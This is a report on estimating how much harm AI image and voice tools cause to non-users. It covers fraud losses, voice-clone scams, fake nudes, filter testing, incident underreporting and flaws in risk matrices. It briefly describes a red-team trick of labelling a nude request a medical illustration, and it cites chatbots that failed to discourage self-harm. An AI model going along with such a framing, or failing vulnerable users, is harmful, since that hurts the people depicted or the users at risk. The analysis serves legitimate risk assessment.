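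Measuring losses as a share of savings instead of in dollars improves the estimate, but it is still imperfect. A student with $200 in the bank who loses $80 has also lost 40%, and may earn it back in a day. A retired person with few savings but a good pension and a paid-off house may cope better than others who lose the same share. Developers would most like to know whether the victim then missed a rent payment or went without medicine, but complaint forms mostly don't collect that information.

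Developers can work out which kinds of fraud tend to take everything a victim has, even though they can't look up the savings of people they have never met. In some of the most costly impersonation scams, a fake security alert persuades people to move their money somewhere "safe". The FTC (2026) reports that these victims' losses are "often limited only by their available funds", so the average dollar loss depends heavily on how much money the victims have. A scam that asks for a fixed sum, such as $8,000 for bail, does the most damage to people who can barely afford it.

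### Fear, shame and lost health

The FINRA Investor Education Foundation, an American non-profit, measured some effects of fraud that dollar totals leave out. It surveyed 600 self-reported victims of financial fraud for *Non-Traditional Costs of Financial Fraud* (2015). Nearly two-thirds reported at least one serious non-financial effect. Half reported severe stress, 44% anxiety, 38% difficulty sleeping and 35% depression. Nearly half blamed themselves.

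Nearly half of the victims surveyed had indirect costs on top of the original loss, such as late fees, legal fees and bounced cheques. For 29% these costs came to more than $1,000, and 9% had declared bankruptcy because of the fraud.

These percentages are old and come from self-identified victims who judged for themselves what the fraud had caused. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the depression may have begun earlier or had other causes. It also covered financial fraud in general, and someone who loses money in a bad investment over several months may feel differently from someone who spends ten minutes believing that a grandchild is hurt.

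Fraud can also affect victims' families. *Not a Victimless Crime* (2014), an interview study by the criminologists Button, Lewis and Tapley, describes victims in England and Wales whose marriages and family relationships suffered, and whose mental or physical health declined. Some had thought about suicide or attempted it. Like the interviews about sexual images, these interviews are good evidence that fraud can do such harm but poor evidence of how often it does.

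Shame is also one reason victims stay silent. A grandparent who hides the loss from the family gets no help from them and may not tell the bank in time to stop the payment. If relatives find out, they may question whether the grandparent should still manage money alone. For some people, losing that independence would be worse than losing the $8,000.

Financial loss reflects harm least well in sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more images. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about it in 2025. Victims under 20 filed 11,316 of them and lost about $1.3 million, or $115 each on average. Those aged 60 and over lost an average of about $2,400. A developer that graded sextortion by financial loss would conclude that it hurts victims aged 60 and over about twenty times as much as those under 20. Louise took an overdose after a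 woman threatened to share her images, but her case might have added nothing to the recorded losses.

A fraud that fails can still hurt people in ways that loss statistics don't measure. Roughly four in five people who reported an imposter scam in 2025 lost no money. Most of them probably deleted a text message and felt annoyed at worst, but some will have heard what sounded like a grandchild crying before they realised it was a trick.

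### The person deceived and the person copied

The telephone fraud has a second victim, the grandchild whose voice the scammer copied. In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) provide a way to distinguish these victims. They collected 35 reported incidents from 2019 to 2023 in which a speech generator caused harm, and recorded who was responsible, who was affected and how.

An affected person can be the subject of a speech generator, can interact with it, can suffer because of it, or can be excluded from it. One person can be in several of these positions, and one incident can involve several people. The responsible party is either a creator, who invests in training a system, or a deployer, who uses an existing one, and either may or may not intend harm. Hutiri and colleagues found no incident in which someone had built a speech generator in order to hurt people. The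 incidents they do describe follow several different routes:

| Incident | Who causes the harm | Whose voice it is | Who believes the voice | Who is hurt, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent scam | A scammer using an existing tool | The grandchild's | The grandparent | Grandchild: impersonation and identity theft. Grandparent: financial loss and distress |
| Fake recording of a politician | Usually anonymous deployers | The politician's | Listeners | Politician: impersonation, sometimes defamation. Public: less trust in real information |
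| Hoax call that sends armed police to a home ("swatting") | An anonymous caller, and police who act on the call | Nobody's in particular | Police officers | Residents: injury, property damage and distress |
| Voice actor's recordings used to train a product | Companies that build and sell synthetic voices | The actor's | Nobody has to | Actor: loss of control over the voice and loss of income |

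In the swatting case, the residents suffer most, even though they do not hear the voice and it is not copied from theirs. The police officers are deceived but are also partly responsible for the injuries. A developer that considers only the person on the telephone would miss the residents.

Voice actors can lose work to synthetic voices even when no criminal is involved. Some signed contracts in 2005 or 2016 that permitted unlimited use of their recordings, long before anyone could have explained to them what generative AI would do. A company later built a synthetic voice that customers could use instead of hiring the actor. The developer itself causes this loss, so checking customers for scammers does not prevent it.

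The grandchild's losses are harder to measure. They may never learn of the call. If they do, they may feel guilty about having posted the video clip, or find that the grandparent now hangs up on them, which could be dangerous in a real emergency. Loss statistics capture little of this. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type and counts the person who files it, who here would probably be the grandparent. The copied person is easier to find in incident reports. Hutiri and colleagues recorded impersonation in 20 of their 35 incidents, and actual or potential financial loss in six.

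The distinction matters for release policy because the two victims need different safeguards. A developer can require proof that a speaker agreed to the cloning, or limit its voice cloner to a small group of partners, as OpenAI did in 2024. Either measure protects the grandchild, and it protects the grandparent from a call in the grandchild's voice. But the scammer can switch to a stock voice and pose as a police officer who has arrested the grandchild, and the grandparent may still lose $8,000. A developer that counts only unauthorised clones would miss this loss and conclude that its safeguard had worked.

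### Larger losses, more victims or less work for the scammer?

The harm that a voice tool adds depends on whether it leads each victim to pay more, leads more people to pay, or merely saves the scammer time.

Increasing the number of victims and increasing the amount each one loses can produce the same total loss but differ in severity. Suppose a gang makes 1,000 calls a week and ten people pay $8,000 each. If a voice cloner doubles either the number who pay or the amount each pays, the gang takes $160,000 a week. If each victim starts with $20,000 and wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, doubling the amount is about 1.6 times as bad as doubling the number of victims, because it leaves each victim with $4,000 instead of $12,000.

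The FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately in 2025. It received 22,364 that year, with losses of $893 million. The average loss was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of the losses. The FTC's summary of fraud trends for the same year has no separate figure for AI.

It would be easy to conclude that AI doubles the loss per victim, but the comparison mixes different crimes. Investment fraud, by far the costliest common type, makes up about 19% of AI-related complaints and 7% of all complaints. Comparing losses within each type gives a less dramatic result:

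| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $1,700 | $1,400 |

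(In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment.)

AI-related complaints have higher average losses mostly because of the types of crime they involve. Among complaints with a listed crime type, the average loss was about $59,200 for AI-related complaints and $26,400 for all complaints. If each AI-related complaint had involved the overall average loss for its crime type, the AI-related average would have been about $49,400. So about 70% of the difference comes from which crimes people link with AI. The remaining 30% may reflect better deception, or scammers using their best tools on the richest targets.

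Grandparent scams belong to the confidence and romance category, where AI-related losses were about a quarter lower than average. The FBI puts losses from these "distress" scams at over $5 million in 2025, equal to about 625 frauds of $8,000. These figures give a developer of a voice cloner no reason to assume that scams with a cloned voice cause larger losses than scams without one.

The AI label is unreliable because the FBI applies it when a complaint mentions artificial intelligence. Most people who hear a good voice clone won't know it was one, and the FBI believes that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. The label could also include cases in which the scammers used no AI, such as a fake investment in an "AI trading system".

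The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, has tried to correct for what victims don't report. It estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025 and all online crime cost $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Each estimate is about seven times the FBI's figure, which suggests that the Federation multiplied both FBI figures by the same number. If so, the $6.3 billion estimate adds no information about how often victims fail to notice AI.

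Evidence that AI increases the number of victims is indirect. Fraud reports to the FTC stayed stable in 2024, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More convincing scams could explain this, but so could a change in who reports fraud. In 2025 the number of reports rose too, from 2.6 million to 3 million. The FBI has no count of AI-related complaints for earlier years, so nobody can yet tell from its data whether they are growing faster than other complaints.

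AI that saves scammers time can harm other people if it leads the scammers to contact more of them. The FBI reports that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run many cryptocurrency investment scams with the forced labour of trafficking victims. If a gang replaced some of that labour with chatbots and contacted the same people, those people would lose no more than before. But cheaper labour gives the gang a reason to contact more people. Hutiri and colleagues expect speech generators to make consumer fraud more frequent, because anyone can now clone a voice cheaply, anonymously and without technical skill. Their two examples of this kind of harm can't confirm that, because in both, journalists cloned their own voices to show that a bank or tax office's security check would accept them, and nobody lost money.

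For now, a developer of a voice tool has better grounds to assume that each victim will lose about as much as victims of similar frauds already do, and to treat the number of victims as the main unknown. The developer can't settle the question by testing the model. Hutiri and colleagues class financial loss as a "non-testable" harm because it depends on what people do with the voice after the model produces it.

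### When the bank pays the money back

A refund can remove much of the harm, but the source of the money matters. If a bank freezes a transfer before the scammer withdraws it, the money isn't lost. The FTC (2025) reports that in 2024 the FBI and its banking partners froze $469 million of the $651.5 million at stake in 2,651 cases. In one of those cases, an older person who had wired $49,500 after a fake computer warning reported it quickly, and the full amount was frozen for possible recovery.

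If the scammer already has the money, a refund only passes the loss to someone else. Since October 2024, British rules have required payment firms to refund most people whom a scammer tricks into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it split the cost. American law generally protects customers when a thief makes a transfer without permission, but not when the thief talks the customer into making it. A grandparent persuaded over the phone to transfer $8,000 could therefore lose little or nothing in Britain but the full amount in the United States.

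Fraud losses are usually less severe when a bank refunds the victim. Spread over a million customers, $8,000 comes to less than one cent each. A developer still shouldn't count the refunded fraud as zero, because the bank is also a non-user and has lost $8,000 to the scammer. A developer that uses official loss figures should also check whether refunds have already been deducted, or it may subtract them twice.

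A late refund is worth less to someone with few savings. The FTC sued the operators of one billing and imposter scheme, Legion Media, in 2024 and sent their victims more than $27 million in December 2025. A victim who needed the money for rent might have moved out before it arrived.

A refund does not undo the fraud's other harms. The grandparent may still sleep badly, and relatives may still want to take over the bank account. The grandchild gets nothing from the bank because they lost no money, and the scammer still has a copy of their voice.

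## Estimating how often harm will happen

Victims' accounts help a developer judge how bad a fake nude or a fraud is, but not how many a new product will cause. To estimate that, the developer must first decide what to count. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) suggest using the same form for every such question, which is how many harmful events happen in a certain period among a certain group exposed to a risk in a certain way. For a photo editor, a developer might ask how many of the people in uploaded photographs will appear in a sexualised image within a year, or how many edits will produce such an image. The two answers can differ widely because one user can make fifty images of the same girl.

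### Evidence before release

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system do what its rules forbid. If a tester gets a photo editor to produce a nude by calling the image a medical illustration, the developer learns that this method works, but not how many members of the public will look for it or find it.

Developers can turn such attacks into automated tests. For its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran thousands of hostile prompts through a version of its video generator that didn't refuse requests, then measured how much of the unsafe output the product's filters caught. The filters caught 98.40% of the sexual content that used a real person's likeness.

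A small test can make a filter look more reliable than the evidence justifies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 0.52% of prompts designed to produce sexual images led to an unsafe image that would have reached the user, compared with 2.07% for the previous product. The difference was not statistically significant. These percentages would match a test of 193 prompts with one failure for the new model and four for the old one. If the test was that size, the new result is consistent with any true failure rate from about 0.01% to nearly 3%.

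The test result also depends on who or what labels an output unsafe. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, an automated grader labeled each image ten times and the company used the consensus. Using the consensus reduces random mistakes, but not mistakes the grader makes every time.

OpenAI warns that its test figures do not represent how often prompts like those tested arise in real use. A refusal test estimates what share of attempts will succeed under the test's conditions, not how many people will make an attempt.

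To estimate how often harm will happen, a developer needs experience with similar products. OpenAI based Sora 2's safeguards partly on its experience with the first Sora and its image generators. But old data can mislead if the new product is better. OpenAI expected that Images 2.5, without safeguards, would allow more convincing deepfakes because its images were more realistic. People who had given up on the older tool might therefore try again.

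A company without an earlier product can start with a small group of users, as OpenAI did when it released Sora 2 by limited invitation. But the first invited users may behave better than the public, and a small trial may end before a rare harm appears.

### Harms that developers leave off the list

Developers test only for harms that someone has thought of. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) studied which harms developers write down. It used 461,181 model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face, collected as of July 2024. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections contained no real information, mostly because the developer had left the default template in place. A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the rest.

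Rao and colleagues compared the risks listed in model cards with 967 risks that researchers had named and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Malicious use made up 4% of the risks in the model cards, 17% of the researchers' risks and over 22% of the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of the incidents. Developers were sometimes vague when they did mention a relevant risk. One card for a text-to-video model listed "outputs realistic faces" but not whom the faces might hurt.

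These shares don't measure how likely any harm is, because the incidents come largely from news reports and many of the cards repeat one another. Hugging Face hosts work by individuals as well as large companies, so its cards may not reflect what a large company considers in private. But the gap between 4% and 22% is wide enough that a developer should compare its own list of risks with recorded incidents before deciding what to test.

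### Two hundred images a day

Suppose a company is about to release a photo-editing feature and expects 10 million edits a day. It assumes that 0.1% of them will be attempts to sexualise a real person, and that its filters will block 98% of those attempts. The calculation is:

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 200

The feature would produce 200 sexualised images a day, or 73,000 a year. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The ranges are invented, but they are wider for inputs that a developer is likely to know less well.

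| Input | Starting value | Favourable value | Images a day | Unfavourable value | Images a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a day | 10 million | 8 million | 160 | 12 million | 240 |
| Share that are attempts | 0.1% | 0.01% | 20 | 1% | 2,000 |
| Share of attempts blocked | 98% | 99.5% | 50 | 95% | 500 |

Before release, the share of attempts matters most. It changes the result a hundredfold, and no laboratory test can measure it. The block rate changes the result tenfold, and the effect of a small drop is easy to underestimate. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of images because the filters miss 4% instead of 2%.

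The feature would produce 4 images a day if all three inputs took their favourable values, and 6,000 if all three took their unfavourable values. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A company still has to decide whether to release the feature, so it could treat the wide range as a reason to release it to a limited group first and measure the share of attempts.

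It is hard to estimate the number of victims from the 98% figure alone, because that number also depends on how many attempts users make. If they make 100 attempts a day, two get through, and if they make a million, 20,000 do. The rate also describes single attempts, and one user can make many. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a user who tried 35 times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting an image. Real users may do better, because they can learn from each refusal.

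Even an exact count of images wouldn't give the number of victims. The 200 images might show 200 people, or four people 50 times each. Some might not be sexual, since an attempt can get past the filters and still produce a harmless picture. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, about one in ten sexual prompts produced a safe image. The developer therefore needs separate estimates of how many attempts that get past the filters produce a harmful image, how many of those images show the same person, and how many of them anyone else sees.

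### What a developer can count after release

Once people are using the feature, the developer can replace some of its assumptions with counts. The number of blocked edits is easy to find, but it includes harmless edits blocked by mistake. If the filters wrongly block 0.5% of harmless edits, they stop about 50,000 of those a day along with 9,800 real attempts. Counting every block as an attempt would then overestimate the attempts about sixfold. Reviewers can correct the estimate by checking a sample of the blocked edits.

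Images that the filters miss are harder to count. If there are 200 among nearly 10 million completed edits, reviewers who checked 100,000 at random would expect to find only two. They would also have to recognise that each picture showed a real person who hadn't agreed to it.

The developer can search more efficiently by investigating accounts that its filters have already flagged. For Sora, OpenAI combines automation with human review to look for patterns of misuse. Investigators can count the images a user made and the people shown in them, but they will probably miss a user who never triggered a filter. And if the developer has published the model's weights, it generally can't see what people do with their copies.

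Platforms can also scan what users post. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes automated checks of everything in Sora's feed, along with human reviewers who focus on the highest-impact harms. These checks can count videos in the feed, but not a video that someone downloads and sends to a school group chat. Abuse reports reveal some of the remaining cases, but the number of reports doesn't show how many people were harmed, because ten people may report one video while nobody reports another.

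Public incident databases give a minimum estimate of how often harm happens. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for investment scams in which Americans lost money to deepfakes. The search found 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025. The model estimated that the 21 entries represented between 23 and 970,166 cases of harm. The range is wide because one entry can describe a single victim or a wave of scams.

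A rising count of harms may only reflect wider use. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. These harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But all conversations in which users sought this support rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third. These figures are rough, extrapolated largely from OpenAI's data to other companies' chatbots.

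Mengesha and colleagues could not do the same for deepfake investment scams. People rarely report failed attempts, so nobody knows how many attempts there are.

### Why harm to non-users goes unrecorded

The 15-year-old in the test case has no account with the company whose tool made the fake nude, and she probably can't identify the company. She may instead tell her parents, her school or the police, or ask the platform that hosts the group chat to remove the image. They may not know which tool the classmate used either. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, observes that outsiders generally can't tell which model a harmful system uses.

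OpenAI adds an invisible watermark and information about an image's origin to files from Images 2.5. This could help a school or the police identify the tool, if they know to check. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* covers published safety frameworks from eleven developers. Only two of the frameworks include some form of downstream attribution, such as NVIDIA's watermarks, and six explicitly include a channel for reporting problems. The companies may describe other channels elsewhere.

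A case also has to pass six stages before it appears in a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

1. Somebody can detect the harm.
2. Somebody recognises that AI was involved.
3. Somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The case fits the database's definition of an incident.

The fake nude case might well drop out at the fourth stage, because the school has good reason to keep it confidential. Losses compound from stage to stage. If half the cases at each stage got through, only one in 64 would reach the database.

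Recorded incidents are a biased sample. Allmendinger and colleagues note that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. None of the 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes a child's own account, and all of them came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms.

A developer can try to correct for missing reports. If only 4.8% of fraud victims complain, as in the study that the FTC cites, each complaint represents about 21 victims. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the surveys behind the 4.8% figure date from 2005 to 2017. The multiplier of 21 is also an average, so it may be too high for large losses and too low for small ones.

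For sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys instead of incident reports. A survey can reach victims who never complained and don't know which tool someone used against them. Because these victims can't identify the tool, a survey can't establish how many victims each company's product has. But if a developer estimates more victims for its own product than a reliable survey finds in total, its estimate is too high.

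New reporting laws leave much of this gap open. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, but none of the three test cases would qualify. The EU AI Act covers a wider range of serious incidents, but only for certain kinds of AI system, and the European Commission's reporting template focuses on harm to users. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither law requires authorities to publish the reports.

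Abraham and colleagues propose extending the EU's reporting duty to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. A company can report only the harms it knows about, so the duty would work only alongside a way for victims, schools and the police to tell the right developer about harms such as fake nudes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes work on supporting voluntary reports from the public as limited.

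### The harm that a release adds

Even a perfect count of the harm people do with a tool can overstate the effect of releasing it, because some of them would have done the same harm with another tool. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call the harm added by the release marginal risk. They developed a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of models with published weights, compared with closed models and older technology, but a developer can apply the idea to any release.

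1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without the model.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

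Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to fake intimate images. People had long made them with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 before the current image models existed. But newer open models let people without technical skill make sexual images of a specific person. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so stopping their spread is impractical. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk. They saw more promise in acting against the distribution of the images and against models adapted specifically to make them.

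Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven studies of misuse and found all of them incomplete in some way except one, on child sexual abuse material. For voice-cloning scams, they examined a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone. It identified the threat and stated its assumptions clearly, but it contained little analysis of how well existing defences worked and barely compared open tools with closed ones or other technologies.

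An incomplete study leaves the added risk unknown rather than showing that it is low. For voice cloning, the main unknown is still whether it leads more people to pay scammers. A developer would need to compare how often a scam succeeds when the caller sounds like the victim's grandchild with how often it succeeds when the caller is a stranger crying on a bad line.

### "Others already offer this"

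A developer may argue that its photo editor adds no risk at all:

1. People can already make fake nudes with other tools.
2. Anyone who would misuse the new editor would otherwise use one of those tools.
3. The other tools are just as easy to use and just as widely available.
4. Releasing the editor therefore causes no additional fake nudes.

The first premise is true, since open image models are already in circulation.

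The second premise, that users would otherwise have used another tool, is probably true of some users and false of others. If three-quarters of the people who make the 200 daily images would have used another tool, and everyone makes the same number of images, the release adds 50 images a day, or 18,250 a year. The developer can't observe what these people would have done, but it might learn something by tracking what happens when a competing tool closes or tightens its filters.

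Substitution also reduces how much harm the developer's own filters prevent. Some blocked users will use another tool, so blocking 9,800 attempts a day prevents fewer than 9,800 images. A developer that cites substitution to defend a release should also account for it when estimating the benefit of its filters.

The third premise is the weakest. Anyone with enough skill and patience could already make fake nudes in Photoshop, yet Kapoor and colleagues still found that easier tools added considerable risk. A teenager who wouldn't search for a "nudification" site, pay for it and upload a classmate's picture might type a request into an editor already on their phone. An app with tens of millions of users may have the same capability as an obscure website, but it reaches many people who would never have looked for the website.

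The argument also fails when every developer relies on it. Suppose five companies offer similar editors, and 1,000 people a day each use one of them to make a fake nude. If one company withdrew its editor, all of its users would switch to another. If all five withdrew, 100 people would use an open model and the other 900 would give up. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would prevent nothing, although together they could prevent 900 images a day.

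A similar problem arises when companies release products one after another. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the harm that existed just before it, every developer can describe its own contribution as modest. After the tenth release, total harm is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations as well as the present one. A developer could therefore estimate the added harm twice, first against the tools now available and then against a market in which its competitors had also withheld the feature. If capable open models are already widespread, the two estimates may be close. If only a few companies can offer the feature, the second may be much higher, and an agreement among them could prevent harm that none could prevent alone. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that developers can use their method to identify such opportunities but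 not to make companies cooperate.

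## Multiplying likelihood by severity

A developer can calculate expected harm by multiplying its estimate of how severe a harm is by its estimate of the harm's probability or frequency. Suppose a voice tool leads to ten frauds of $50 every month and one fraud of $200,000 every four years. The expected loss is $6,000 a year from the small frauds and $50,000 a year from the large one, so the large fraud accounts for most of the total despite being much rarer.

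Together the frauds have an expected cost of $56,000 a year. The calculation makes sense because every quantity has a unit, and frauds per year multiplied by dollars per fraud gives dollars per year. A developer has no such unit for the humiliation of a 15-year-old, and may have only a rough idea of the likelihood. Organisations in this position often use a risk matrix to multiply levels of likelihood and severity instead of quantities.

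### How a five-by-five matrix produces a score

A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity levels. Matrices are common in the oil and gas industry, where they usually have five rows and five columns, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary in the petroleum journal JPT of a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel.

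1. Divide likelihood and severity into five bands each, and number the bands from 1 to 5.
2. List the harms that could happen.
3. Choose a likelihood band and a severity band for each harm.
4. Multiply the two numbers to get a score.
5. Deal with the highest scores first.

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
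| Likelihood 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Likelihood 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Likelihood 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Likelihood 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Teams usually colour the cells as well. Green means the risk is acceptable, yellow means the team should watch it and reduce it if possible, and red means the team must act. A company might colour scores up to 4 green, scores from 5 to 12 yellow and anything higher red. If it rated fake nudes at 4 for both likelihood and severity, they would score 16, which is red.

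The numbers look like measurements, but they come from ordinal scales, so a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2.

### Which AI developers publish a score

Few AI developers publish anything like this grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, mentions basic risk matrices in some developers' frameworks and cites the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's document, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), multiplies three factors instead of two:

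risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Likelihood, severity and observability each range from 1 to 4. Severity is the sum of points for how long a hazard lasts and how suddenly it begins. Observability is the sum of points for how hard the hazard is to detect and to predict. The final score is the product of all three, so it lies between 1 and 64.

This definition of severity leaves out how many people a hazard hurts and how badly. A fake nude that spreads at once and never disappears would get the maximum score of 4, and so would a sudden theft of $10 that is never refunded. NVIDIA's sample entry gives disinformation a score of 49, which is impossible under its own table, where the highest score below 64 is 48. The entry is part of a template, so the number may be a placeholder.

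Before this detailed scoring, NVIDIA screens each model by rating its intended use, capabilities and autonomy from 1 to 5 and keeping the highest rating. Speech synthesis counts as a 2 and image manipulation as a 3. A voice cloner made for entertainment and with no autonomy would therefore get a 2. The only requirement listed for that level is that engineers document their test results.

Other large developers say they consider both likelihood and severity but do not publish a multiplied score. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for some risks, Anthropic includes likelihood among its seven factors, and Microsoft's teams consider several factors before choosing low, moderate or high. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" rather than measurable conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that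 many thresholds are only implied by a company's chosen response, such as restricting access.

European rules may lead to more scoring. CSET explains that under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers can express these estimates as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format, in words or numbers. Some signatories may therefore use matrices that the public hasn't seen.

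### A lower score for a much larger loss

Suppose a company is assessing two features that criminals could use to steal from non-users. It rates severity by the loss per victim, with level 1 under $10,000, level 2 up to $1 million and level 3 up to $100 million. It rates likelihood by the number of victims a year, with level 2 at 10 to 1,000 and level 5 at over 100,000.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
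|---|---|---|
| Loss per victim | $9,000 (level 1) | $1.1 million (level 3) |
| Victims a year | 900,000 (level 5) | 100 (level 2) |
| Score | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Total loss a year | $8.1 billion | $110 million |

Feature B gets the higher score, although feature A costs about 74 times as much. This error occurs because the upper limit of each severity band is 100 times that of the band below, but the label rises only by 1.

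The company could just as well label the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Every harm would stay at the same level and the levels would stay in the same order, but feature A would now score 1 × 16 = 16 and feature B 4 × 2 = 8. The ranking reverses only because the labels changed, and either set of labels is valid on an ordinal scale. Vei and colleagues work from rankings of harms partly to avoid such arbitrary numbers.

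Numbering the levels from the other end also reverses the ranking. According to JPT, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined 30 petroleum papers that recommended and demonstrated matrices, and five of them used 1 for the worst level instead of the mildest. With that numbering, feature A scores 5 × 1 = 5 and feature B scores 3 × 4 = 12. The lowest score marks the greatest risk, so feature A comes first.

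Scores also depend on where the band edges fall. If a safeguard cut the loss from feature B by 10%, to $990,000 per victim, the feature's score would fall from 6 to 4 and the safeguard would prevent $11 million in losses. Another safeguard that halved the number of victims of feature A would prevent more than $4 billion in losses, but that feature's score would stay at 5 because 450,000 victims is still level 5. A team trying to lower its scores as cheaply as possible might well choose the first safeguard.

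### Cox's case against risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described the faults behind this example in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One is poor resolution, which means that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Cox puts that share at less than 10% in some cases. Matrices can also give very different risks the same rating. Feature B's cell, for example, covers harms from 10 people losing just over $1 million each to 1,000 people losing $100 million each, a range of about $10 million to $100 billion in total.

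Cox then worked out three conditions a matrix must meet to be minimally reliable. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, describes them.

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is greater than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: if likelihood and severity both rise gradually, a risk cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
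- Consistent colouring: as far as possible, equal risks at the top and bottom of the range get the same colour.

Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets all these conditions. The row for the lowest likelihood and the column for the lowest severity are entirely green, the cell with the highest likelihood and severity is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

The reason is clearest when both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided into thirds. The cell for the lowest likelihood and highest severity then includes a harm with a likelihood of 0.01 and a severity of 1, which gives an expected harm of 0.01. The green corner cell includes a harm with a likelihood and severity of 0.3 each, which gives an expected harm of 0.09. Colouring the first cell red would therefore rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

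An unlikely catastrophe belongs in that first cell. The thousand abusive messages, if a rater scores them separately, belong in the opposite corner, which has high likelihood and low severity. A consistent three-by-three matrix colours both cells green. A developer may have good reasons to colour an unlikely catastrophe red, but the matrix's colours then no longer reflect expected harm.

Even in this matrix, the colours reliably show which of two risks is greater only if one is red and the other green. The matrix has one red cell and five green ones, so if risks were spread evenly across its nine cells, only about 12% of pairs could be ranked this way.

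The worst errors arise when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe harms are rarer. Cox illustrated this with a two-by-two matrix in which likelihood equals a constant minus severity. It has one low cell, two medium cells and one high cell. With a constant of 0.75 and both scales divided at 0.5, three harms might look like this:

| Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Expected harm | Rating |
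|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and common | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| In between | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | Low |
| Severe and rare | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

The harm with the lowest rating has the greatest expected harm, and every harm rated medium on this line has a lower expected harm than every harm rated low. Tossing a coin to rank a medium harm against a low one on this line would give the right order half the time, but following the matrix would always give the wrong one. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

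Frequency and severity are probably often negatively correlated. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015) that organisations have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. They tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation was −0.81, and the risks that the matrix rated low differed from one another by a factor of 1,000.

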